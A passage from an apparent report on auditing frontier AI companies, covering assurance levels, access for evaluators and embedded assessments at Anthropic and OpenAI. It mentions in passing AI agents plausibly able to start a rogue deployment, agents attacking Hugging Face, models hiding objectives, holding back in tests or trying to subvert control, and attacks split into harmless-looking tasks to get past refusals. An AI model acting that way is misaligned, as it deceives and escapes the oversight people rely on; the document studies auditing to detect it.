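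Even with better definitions, much of the assessment involves checking that a model lacks something it might hide. *Position* (2026) argues that behavioural tests work well for specific capabilities but are fragile evidence that a model has no hidden objective. It recommends that regulators set different standards of proof for claims about capabilities and claims about hidden objectives, and require evidence from inside the model for the latter.

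### Checking a company against its own rules

An auditor can also take the criterion from the developer's safety framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes reviews in which an outside party assesses whether a company follows its own framework. When it was written, 12 companies had published frameworks, and Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had committed to commissioning such reviews.

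The reviewer can grade each commitment as written, which takes little work but leaves much to interpretation. A more exact method is to turn each commitment into an objective and then into controls, the specific measures meant to achieve it. In an example from Homewood and colleagues, the objective is to keep a safety case accurate after a model's release, and the controls include appointing two people to monitor it, reviewing the threats every quarter and holding a meeting after each release. The reviewer tests a random selection of controls and records whether the company has carried them out. A third method is to grade how well established each process is, on a five-step scale from improvised to optimised.

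Some commitments are so loose that a company can hardly break them. Homewood and colleagues cite an Anthropic framework under which the company "may also solicit external expert input" before certain decisions. Anthropic would comply whether or not it asked anyone. Homewood and colleagues suggest that the framework specify the circumstances in which Anthropic must consult experts.

A precisely worded framework can still be weak. If a company promises only to hold a meeting whenever a model passes a danger threshold, it can pass a compliance review by holding those meetings, even if it then releases every model. Homewood and colleagues therefore distinguish compliance reviews from adequacy reviews, in which reviewers judge whether the framework and the company's implementation of it are good enough to control the risk.

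Companies can also change their frameworks. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them. By August 2026 it covered only AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, The Next Web reports. Anthropic said its models might give such people significant help but did not meet the new threshold. A reviewer using the old wording might have reached the opposite conclusion about the same models. Compliance reviews should state which version of the framework they used and what has changed since the last one.

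### Right about the part, wrong about the company

An auditor can check a well-written claim correctly and still leave readers with a false picture of the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, and their 2026 proposal describes four forms of it.

Portfolio blindness means auditing one system and overlooking a riskier one. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an unreleased model, Model 2, that was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and had not gone through the full set of pre-release tests. An auditor could have assessed Mythos 5 correctly without knowing that Model 2 existed. METR tried to avoid this problem in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* by assessing whole companies, including their most capable internal models.

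Configuration drift happens when the system changes after the audit, even if the underlying model stays the same. The developer might relax a filter, connect the model to a new tool or send some users' requests to a different model. Anthropic loosened the biology safeguards on one of its public models during 2026. An audit finished before that change would have described safeguards that were no longer in place.

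Parts that are safe separately may also be unsafe together, which Brundage and colleagues call non-compositional safety. For example, a model may refuse to plan a cyberattack when a user asks in a chat, but complete every step when software divides the attack into twenty ordinary-looking tasks. An auditor who tested only the chat would see the model refuse and not discover that it could still be used for an attack.

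A boundary mismatch occurs when an auditor examines a well-protected route to a model but misses an unprotected one. Anthropic confirmed in April 2026 that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get a key to its models. For about two weeks, this route gave access to Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models, without the biological filters. Testing the security of the public product would not have revealed the flaw. According to Anthropic, nobody took the model or reached customers' data, and the company cut off access to Mythos Preview within 90 minutes of learning of the problem.

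Because of these errors, Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover the whole company, which takes far more work than testing one product. A narrower audit can still be useful if the auditor knows about the systems and routes it left out and lists them in the report.

### Claims that resist verification

Some claims can be measured in principle, but the estimates fall too close to a threshold to settle them. In August 2026 Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. In November METR estimated that a newer internal model sped up research by a factor of about 1.9, possibly as much as 3. Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic could no longer confidently deny having crossed its threshold for automated research. Given such a range, an auditor should report that the evidence doesn't settle the question and state what further evidence would.

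Predictions leave even more room for doubt, but an auditor can still judge whether the developer's argument supports them. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the company's February claim that the risk from automated research was very low. That finding concerns the argument, so the risk may still have been very low.

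Value judgements are different because more evidence would not settle them. In the same February report, Anthropic says it believes its AI development and deployment so far "pass a societal cost-benefit test". An auditor can check the facts behind this claim, such as how well the safeguards work and whether the benefits are real. But people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about how much risk of catastrophe those benefits justify, and whether a company may accept that risk on everyone's behalf. If a public authority sets a limit, an auditor can check whether the evidence shows that the company is within it.

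## Choosing a level of assurance and stating it in the report

Once a claim is precise enough to check, someone has to decide how thoroughly to check it. An auditor who spends three weeks testing a product may reach the same conclusion as one who spends a year inside the company, but the year-long audit deserves more confidence. A government that can't repeat the work has to choose how much confidence it needs, and the auditor has to state in the report how much the audit provides.

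### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants already work with two levels of confidence. A company's annual audit gives reasonable assurance. The auditors test the company's internal controls, confirm balances with its banks and inspect samples of its invoices. They give a positive opinion, for example that the accounts present a fair picture. The assurance is high but not absolute, because auditors see only samples and a good forgery can fool them.

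Limited assurance is common for quarterly or half-yearly figures. The accountants mostly question managers and look for inconsistent numbers. They state their conclusion in the negative, saying that nothing came to their attention to suggest that the figures are wrong. Accountants usually call this work a review and keep the word "audit" for reasonable assurance.

The level of assurance describes confidence in the conclusion, whatever that conclusion is. Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

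### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues (2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The table gives their description of each level, their rough estimate of its cost, and when, as of January 2026, they expected it to be ready.

| | AAL-1 (limited) | AAL-2 (moderate) | AAL-3 (high) | AAL-4 (very high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Months, at least | Several years | Continuous |
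| Evidence seen | Outputs of several model versions, with filters on and off; written statements; a few internal documents | Some model internals; samples of training and test logs; safety cases; decision records; staff interviews | Full model weights; training data; computing records; any process or relevant employee | The same, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and surprise inspections |
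| Can detect | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and paperwork | Carelessness; policies that staff don't follow; cherry-picked test results | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |
| Cannot detect | Abilities that take skill to bring out; undisclosed systems; intentional concealment | Problems in areas not sampled; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring or the hardware supply | Completely new ways to evade checks; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |
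| Example conclusion | Three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | The auditor reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | No undisclosed training run exceeded the agreed size | The company kept to agreed limits on training models for dangerous tasks, even allowing for attempts to evade the checks |
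| Cost | $300,000–$600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
| Expected readiness | Already possible | Early to mid-2026 | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |

At AAL-1 the auditor relies heavily on representations, formal statements by company staff that the auditor takes on trust. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that such work wouldn't count as an audit under some other industries' standards. At AAL-2 the auditor still uses the company's documents as a guide but draws conclusions mainly from direct evidence. For example, the auditor repeats some of the company's tests and checks that the model being audited is the one customers receive.

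Auditors at both of these levels assume that the company is not deceiving them, so they may find mistakes but are less likely to find fraud. At AAL-3 they start to test that assumption. Everything the company does is in scope by default, and the auditors account for how it uses its computing power, so a large secret training run would show up as unexplained processor time. They still have to assume that their monitoring works and that at least one of the several auditors is honest and competent.

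AAL-4 uses methods from arms control. Several independently chosen teams would inspect sites at short notice, offer rewards to whistleblowers and take apart samples of hardware to look for tampering. Brundage and colleagues think governments may need this level to verify an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China.

The gap in Anthropic's biological-weapons filters, which were off for about a year on its contractors' platforms, shows how the levels differ. An AAL-1 auditor testing the public product would have found the filters working. An AAL-2 auditor might have found the gap, but only if the sample included a contractor platform. An AAL-3 auditor would have had the authority and time to examine every platform. AAL-4 would have added little, because its extra checks are designed to catch deliberate deception and Anthropic apparently didn't know about the gap.

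Brundage and colleagues say the cost estimates have very high uncertainty. At the staff costs used in the earlier staffing calculation, $300,000 to $600,000 pays for 7 to 14 months of one specialist's time, and $1 million pays for about two years. Each thorough audit in that calculation took 12 person-years and cost $6 million, so an AAL-2 audit covering several catastrophic risks could cost far more than $1 million.

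### Has anyone reached AAL-2?

Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to be ready by a date that has now passed, but it is not clear that any audit has reached that level. The best-known outside assessments of 2026 went beyond AAL-1 in some ways and fell short of AAL-2 in others. The window for METR's four-company risk assessment lasted only a month, from 16 February to 16 March.

Assessments inside companies have been even shorter. METR's work inside Anthropic took three weeks. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a six-day assessment at OpenAI, in which METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, investigated a hacking incident. The investigators could not query the model involved, and the incident was so large that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

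OpenAI's November agreements with four outside assessors may lead to longer assessments. Mowshowitz welcomes them but argues that they don't provide the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. AAL-2 doesn't require that much access, so the assessments could still reach AAL-2 if they last for months and cover the company's practices as well as its models.

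An evaluator can meet AEF-1, the field's existing voluntary standard, and still fall far short of AAL-2. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), AEF-1 sets a baseline for independence, access and transparency but does not require access to the development process, the code or the people who build the system.

The higher levels also depend on early-stage technology. Google DeepMind (2026) announced a pilot in which outsiders tested a small Gemini model without showing Google their questions. AVERI, the institute that Brundage leads, ran one of the tests. The model fitted on a single processor, and some of Google's code remained closed to inspection, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The method would have to work at a much larger scale before auditors could use it on the biggest models.

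### Matching the level to the stakes

The White House accord leaves the choice of level open and, as National Law Review notes, sets no detailed technical standards for what auditors must test. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different rigour. Desai's firm sells AI audits and could gain from stricter rules, but the accord does leave this gap.

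The more damage a wrong conclusion could cause, the more assurance is worth buying. Suppose an AAL-1 audit costs $400,000, an AAL-2 audit costs $1 million and an undetected defect would cause $100 million of damage. The extra $600,000 is worth spending if it reduces the chance of such a defect going unnoticed by at least 0.6 percentage points. If the damage would be $10 billion, a reduction of 0.006 percentage points would be enough. Nobody knows these probabilities well, but the calculation shows why the risk of a mistake about biological weapons justifies a much deeper audit than the risk of a mistake about a chatbot's tone.

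Most of the damage from a catastrophe would fall on people other than the developer and its customers. A developer that chose its own level of assurance would therefore tend to buy too little, which is a good reason for a public authority to set the minimum.

The developer's incentive to mislead matters as much as the stakes. Suppose a company has promised to delay a model if it doubles the speed of the company's research, and its staff estimate the effect at 1.9 times. A slightly higher figure could cost the company months of sales. AAL-2 would be a poor choice for checking this estimate, because at that level the auditor assumes the company isn't deceiving them, and here the company has a strong incentive to do so. The same company may have little reason to lie about how often it trains its security staff, so AAL-1 may be enough for checking that claim.

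The level also depends on who will rely on the audit. A business that wants to know whether a model is broadly reliable can accept some uncertainty. A government that uses audits to enforce a limit needs evidence that would convince someone who distrusts the company. Brundage and colleagues say that when the stakes are very high, a very sceptical party would not rely even on AAL-3.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. That group could be defined as companies that, within the past year, produced a system no more than three months behind the best of its time. The claims that most need protection against deception require AAL-3 or above, but Brundage and colleagues judged AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible when they wrote. A regulator that needs more than AAL-2 may therefore have to treat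 the claim as unproven and require extra safeguards in the meantime.

Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle to deep audits. MINT Research reports that from 2028 an Illinois law will require compliance audits of frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A $1 million audit would cost the smallest of these companies 0.2% of revenue. Specialists would be harder to find, and if every developer had to undergo the deepest audit available, few auditors would be left for other work.

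### What the report must state

A report should begin with its scope, meaning the risks, systems and dates the auditor examined. Brundage and colleagues also want it to list what the auditor left out and why. Readers should view an omission very differently if the company refused than if the auditor ran out of time. The report should then state the assurance level, the overall conclusion and any reservations, along with the reasoning behind each conclusion. Another auditor with the same access should be able to repeat the key steps and reach a similar result.

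METR followed some of this practice in its four-company report, giving the assessment dates at the top and stating whether any redactions hid information important to its conclusions. Charnock and colleagues also propose that evaluators list the recommendations the company has not yet addressed.

Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. The public would get a standard summary of the audit's scope, level of assurance and conclusions. If the company writes its own summary, the auditor should attest that it is fair. Standard summaries would let a regulator with few staff compare developers quickly.

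Stating one level for the whole audit can be misleading, because the AAL scale combines several features. An assessment might involve access deep enough for AAL-2 but last only as long as an AAL-1 audit. If the auditor reported the higher level, readers would wrongly assume that the assessment involved months of work. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) deals with a similar problem by using the lowest rating for any stage of a system's development as the overall rating. An auditor could apply the same rule to the AAL scale and report the highest level at which the audit met every requirement.

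### Clean, qualified and adverse opinions

Financial auditors choose from four standard outcomes, which would also work for AI audits. The table gives examples for a claim that, over six months, a developer's filters checked at least 99.9% of exchanges on every route to its models.

| Outcome | When the auditor uses it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clean opinion | The evidence supports the claim | Traffic and filter records match on every route |
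| Qualified opinion | The claim holds apart from a limited problem, or the auditor could not check a limited part of it | The claim holds except on one small test platform |
| Adverse opinion | The claim is wrong in ways that affect the whole picture | The filters were off on several main routes |
| Refusal to give an opinion (a "disclaimer") | The auditor could not see enough to judge, and the missing evidence could change the whole picture | The company would not say which routes exist |

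Choosing between a qualified and an adverse opinion takes more judgement in AI than in accounting. In a company's accounts, an error affecting 0.1% of revenue is usually minor. An unfiltered route that carries 0.1% of a model's traffic could be the most important fact in the report, because a person trying to build a weapon needs only one route. The auditor has to consider who could use the route and what they could do with it, as well as how much traffic it carries.

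Audits need clear rules for refused access, or a developer could avoid a bad result by withholding evidence. Under ISA 705, the international standard on modified audit opinions, an auditor whose client blocks access normally qualifies the opinion or declines to give one. Brundage and colleagues cite that standard but seem to want auditors to go further and count a refusal without adequate justification as evidence against the company. They also want a fair way to settle disputes over access, since a company may have a good reason to refuse, such as a privacy law.

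The rating scheme in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* is stricter still. Its lowest rating is for inadequate access, one step below the rating for failing to meet the industry's baseline expectations. If the auditor can't rate part of one stage because it lacks access, the whole system gets the lowest rating. A developer would do better to show poor results than to hide them. But a company that withheld one legitimate secret would get the same rating as a company that refused to show anything.

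### How wording can overstate a finding

Suppose an auditor tests a model for three weeks and finds no sign that it can help with new kinds of cyberattack. The company could announce the result this way:

> Independent auditors have confirmed that our model poses no cyberattack risk.

The auditor's own conclusion might read:

> From 2 to 20 November 2026 we tested version 3.1, with its filters on and off. We found no evidence that it can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. More skilled testers might get different results. We did not examine the company's other models, and we relied on its statement that customers receive version 3.1. This report provides limited assurance (AAL-1).

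The company's sentence presents a failure to find something as proof that it doesn't exist. It also drops the words "reliably" and "novel", though the model may help with a new attack on the tenth try or be quite good at helping with familiar ones. "Our model" could mean any version, including one released next month. An auditor can reduce the risk of such misstatements by requiring the company to publish the auditor's wording whenever it mentions the audit.

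Careless wording can also exaggerate danger. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies "plausibly" had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, meaning a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge. A headline that left out "plausibly" and "minimal" would make the finding sound more certain and more serious than it was.

### The expectation gap

Even a well-worded report can mislead people who expect too much from audits. Much of the public believes a clean financial audit guarantees that there is no fraud, while auditors see their job as more modest. Brundage and colleagues say this "expectations gap" has persisted despite reforms after scandals such as the 2001 collapse of the American energy company Enron.

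The gap could be wider in AI. Most readers would probably think an auditor had checked whether the company was lying, which auditors at AAL-1 and AAL-2 mostly can't do. Readers may also expect an audit to predict how a model will behave once millions of people use it. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make sure test results mean much outside the settings tested. Stanford researcher Anka Reuel says in the same piece that evaluations are becoming less accurate as AI systems grow more complex.

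Desai warns that customers might mistake limited findings for a broad endorsement if the audit left out major risks. Stating the level of assurance and the exclusions on the report's first page would help, though many people will hear only that the company "passed". A regulator could also forbid companies from advertising an audit without stating its level of assurance, as some countries require lenders to show the full interest rate in their advertisements.

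Auditors can also use the expectation gap as an excuse. After a failure, an audit firm may argue that the public misunderstood its role when the firm had missed something a competent auditor would have caught. Clear criteria and a stated assurance level make it easier to tell a public misunderstanding from an auditor's mistake. For example, if an AAL-2 auditor never interviewed the safety staff, the auditor is at fault, because AAL-2 requires staff interviews.

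### When a conclusion expires

Configuration drift can make an auditor's conclusion misleading within days. A conclusion can also go out of date when nothing at the company changes, because attackers discover new tricks. Test methods have trouble keeping up as well. Systems are evolving faster than the methods used to evaluate them, according to Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

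The simplest answer is an expiry date, but a fixed date is crude because a developer may replace the model before then. Illinois, for example, will require an audit each year, and Anthropic released both Claude Fable 5.1 and its successor in 2026. Brundage and colleagues propose "live certification", in which each conclusion lists the conditions it depends on, and someone flags or downgrades the conclusion when a condition changes. An auditor might write that the cyberattack conclusion above lapses on 28 February 2027, or earlier if the company changes the model's weights, connects the model to new tools or learns that it has helped with a real attack.

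Some parts of a company need checking more often than others. Brundage and colleagues suggest a deep review once or twice a year for slow-moving matters such as governance and safety culture. A new release, a major training run or a serious incident would trigger its own review. They want software to monitor filters, settings and patterns of use continuously, since these can change at any time, and to alert the auditor. This saves skilled labour because people investigate only when something has changed.

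The hard part is deciding which changes to a model call for another review. Accountants have rules of thumb for when an error is large enough to matter, but nobody has agreed how much a model's abilities must change before an auditor should look again. Reviewing every small update would take up most of an auditor's time, but if only large updates triggered a review, a company could make twenty small changes that together produced a very different system. An auditor can guard against this by comparing each version with the one originally audited rather than with the previous one.

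Monitoring from outside has limits too. Researchers are developing "fingerprints" that may detect changes to a model's weights from its answers. Brundage and colleagues found little research on whether such methods can reliably detect changes to filters or to the standing instructions a model receives. A company can change those without changing the weights, so for now an auditor needs either a data feed from inside the company or its promise to report changes, which the auditor would have to take on trust.

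Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators inside companies work continuously and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. Until that is possible, they accept periodic reviews, with extra ones after serious incidents or major changes. Some commercial audits are already moving in this direction. Desai describes a new service from the American accountants' professional body and AIUC, a company that certifies AI agents. The service combines a conventional examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its agents.

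## Giving auditors inside access while protecting secrets

An auditor without inside access has to rely on what the developer says about many things, including whether it has changed its filters since the last audit. The developer could give the auditor access to its models and records, but those records would also help a competitor copy the model or a thief steal it. In 2026 developers and evaluators therefore negotiated over what the evaluators could see, for how long, and what they could publish.

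### What each depth of access adds

Most outside evaluators have had black-box access, meaning they can send a model prompts and read its answers. In 2024, Stephen Casper of MIT and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that testers who see only a model's answers can miss faults they would find by examining its internals. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026), which Casper co-wrote, explains what testers gain at each level of access.

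Even black-box access varies. The public product has filters that can hide what the model can do, and usage limits that may stop testers from collecting enough answers for reliable statistics. A developer can instead give testers a version that doesn't refuse requests, with the filters switched off. It can also show them the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, which helps them distinguish a model that can't do a task from one that is declining or holding back.

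Grey-box access lets testers see some of a model's internals, which may include log-probabilities, a measure of how likely the model was to choose each possible next word. Suppose a model would give a certain dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. A tester who asks 500 times has about a 95% chance of never seeing it. With log-probabilities, the tester can calculate the answer's probability without waiting for it to appear. However, the calculation covers only one exact wording, and the model might express the same idea in many others.

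White-box access covers everything inside the model. Testers can construct an attack rather than guess at one by using gradients, which measure how a small change to an input would alter the output. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a small set of examples. If a model refuses to help with a pathogen, fine-tuning can show whether it lacks the knowledge or has only learned to refuse. The difference matters because someone who stole the weights could fine-tune the model too.

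Auditors need information about the model and how it is deployed, as well as access to the model itself. The gap in Anthropic's biological-weapons filters, for example, came from how the company had set up its contractors' platforms, so even the full weights of Claude would not have revealed it. Charnock and colleagues treat information as a separate kind of access, which includes details of the training data, the safeguards, the company's own test results and the settings in which people use the model.

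They combine the two kinds of access into three access levels. These describe only what the evaluator gets to see, unlike the AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence a conclusion deserves.

| Access level | Model | Information | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model that poses little systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A release with a significant jump in capability |
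| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step-change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the results |

The levels are meant to clarify the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, whose signatories agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. Under the code, "appropriate" can mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or something more innovative, which Charnock and colleagues match to AL1, AL2 and AL3 respectively. If they are right, a developer could comply by offering only black-box access and very little information. A regulator with few staff could prevent this by stating which level each type of release requires.

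Deeper access also carries more risk. An evaluator who can see a model's log-probabilities may be able to work out its size and parts of its design. Someone who studies the filters closely will learn how to get past them, and that knowledge would be valuable to an attacker. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks with precautions that other industries already use, though setting them up takes staff time.

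### Time before release

Full access is of little use if it lasts only an afternoon. With more time, evaluators can design tests for a particular model, fix faulty tests and rerun those that gave surprising results. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by Michael Chen (writing as miclchen), compiles what developers and evaluators had published about testing periods. The table shows some of its entries.

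| Model | Release | Evaluator | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
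| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The European code treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most systemic risks and test methods. AEF-1, the evaluators' standard, states that substantially new systems often require the same amount of time. None of the tests in the table lasted that long, although METR got access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release. The British institute had less than a sixth of the recommended time with Opus 4.6.

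Chen compiled the list with an AI model and spot-checked it, so individual entries may be wrong. The list also omits evaluations of undisclosed length, which may have been longer or shorter. SecureBio's later test of GPT-6.2 Astra took three working weeks from first access to final report, longer than most of the listed evaluations but still short of the standard.

Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because it had too little time. It received one version on 24 January 2026 and another two days later, with the release due on 5 February, and judged that the experiments it needed would take a long time to develop. This was equivalent to an accountant's disclaimer of opinion, and readers learned more from it than they would have from a reassuring result based on a few hurried tests.

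Developers have a commercial reason to keep testing short, because they earn nothing from a finished model until they release it. An evaluator who already works inside the company can start during training, so less of the testing has to fit into the last few weeks before release.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to bringing in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access to its internal systems. Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI the same day. Both companies feared leaks of trade secrets and then negotiated hard for significant control over what the evaluators could publish, according to Reuters reporting in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

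Anthropic moved first. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR had started work with "employee-like access". A month later, on 16 November, OpenAI, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, named four assessors with different jobs:

- **Apollo Research** is looking for signs that models try to subvert their developers' control. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months.
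- **METR** will search OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for misbehaviour that the company's own tests and monitors missed.
- **Transluce**, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks.
- **Goodfire**, which studies the internals of AI models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

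Goodfire's work looks like consulting. Mowshowitz compares it to contract work, and if OpenAI directs it, it would count as a first-party assessment under the ISO/IEC definition. The other three are closer to auditors. The table compares the METR team at Anthropic with the two teams at OpenAI that have published the most detail about their terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
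|---|---|---|---|
| Team and length | Six people | Six people, four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams | Code, data, training results and model versions relevant to agreed claims | A handful of models, selected tests, safety documents and many transcripts |
| What the company can withhold | Customers' data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Anything covered by technical, security or intellectual-property reasons | Anything outside the agreed list |
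| Talking to employees | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | OpenAI selects the staff; Apollo can suggest names | Only researchers OpenAI has approved |
| Publishing | No company veto over findings on risks, incidents and practices | Two public reports, with limits on using what staff say | No results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Redactions | Narrow categories set in advance; METR can object in public | Confidential information, including evidence; Apollo can explain the effect | Non-public information; Transluce can report any meaningful effect on its conclusions |

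The METR team at Anthropic has the broadest access, but it can't routinely see the architecture, the design of the model's network. Anthropic worries about leaks because evaluators may also work for its competitors, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. The company says it will generally try to share architectural details when an assessment really needs them, after an internal review, which leaves Anthropic to judge the need. For example, a design that let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down would be a valuable trade secret but would also make the model harder to monitor.

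Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. METR is in the top tier, with access like an employee's and publication rights similar to the middle tier's.

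SecureBio is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic could keep an unfavourable review private, so a favourable one should carry less weight with readers. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review.

### What employees tell the evaluators

Employees can direct an evaluator to problems that nobody wrote down. At OpenAI, Apollo's staff can speak freely only to people on an approved list. If anyone else approaches them, Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An engineer who isn't on the list and suspects a manager buried a bad test result would have to let the company know about the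 conversation or find another channel.

OpenAI also limits what Apollo can publish. Under the attestation rule, quoted by Mowshowitz, Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions.

There is a reasonable case for such a rule, since employees can be mistaken and an auditor shouldn't publish gossip as fact. But an auditor can already address this by looking for other evidence and stating how strong it is. The rule matters most when an employee describes something that left no record, because only the company can then confirm it, and it may have good reason not to. METR had proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff.

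### Who controls the final report

Letting a developer redact an audit report can protect real secrets without changing the auditor's conclusion, but readers may be unable to check that conclusion. UA.News reports that OpenAI may not withhold data from Apollo merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo says OpenAI may not redact material for that reason either. But OpenAI can still redact the evidence behind a damaging finding if that evidence is confidential.

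These terms are tighter than some earlier ones. When METR and Redwood Research investigated OpenAI's hacking incident in the summer, OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. METR could state at the top of the report whether it thought OpenAI had removed anything important (METR, 2026). For METR's four-company risk assessment, METR could disclose a company's non-public information only with that company's approval.

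An independent reviewer who sees the full text can make redactions easier to trust. In March 2026 Anthropic gave METR the unredacted version of its report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. METR (2026) then assessed the redactions in the public version against four criteria. The public could not check the hidden passages, but knew that an independent reviewer had read them.

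Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the unredacted findings will go to an internal body, the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to that committee. A government could require developers to send the unredacted report to a regulator as well. A few officials with security clearance could then rule on disputed passages, which is far less work than repeating the assessment.

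The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is harder to justify as a way of protecting secrets. Transluce will have access to at least one such model, which the public can't test. It could report whether OpenAI's tests worked on that model without revealing technical details.

### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Critics say the November agreements fall well short of the "employee-like access" that Altman promised after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the assessors have narrow scopes and that only two of the four seem allowed to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages, where they might learn how staff discuss a problem.

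Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of the investigation and has given each assessor different terms. The magazine isn't a disinterested critic, because its parent company has sued OpenAI, but it also cites a footnote in which OpenAI itself acknowledges that METR's assessment will be "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed.

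OpenAI replies that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's outside assurance work, says the company is giving assessors deep access to the tools and models that matter most for checking its safety claims. OpenAI says in its announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, that this access will help them find failures it may not have anticipated.

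The critics are right about the promise, since Transluce itself says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. The assessments may still be useful. Apollo can learn a lot about what training rewarded from the training data and scores, even without access to Slack. Limiting people to the information they need is also ordinary security practice. The weakness is that OpenAI decides what the assessors need, and the assessors themselves may not know what is relevant until they have looked around.

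Anthropic allows broader access because it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything. It wants evaluators to understand its systems almost as well as it does. It compares these evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect.

The state appoints bank examiners, whereas Anthropic chose METR. METR's team is also smaller, with only six people. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. The earlier staffing calculation assumed 12 auditors for each threat. Six people can still investigate a few questions well, but nobody should present their work as an audit of the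 whole company.

Anthropic and Accenture had no model contract to follow. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. A public authority could write standard terms for access, staff interviews and redactions once and apply them to every developer. Small evaluators would then spend less time negotiating with much larger companies, and readers could compare the resulting reports.

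### On-site work and clean teams

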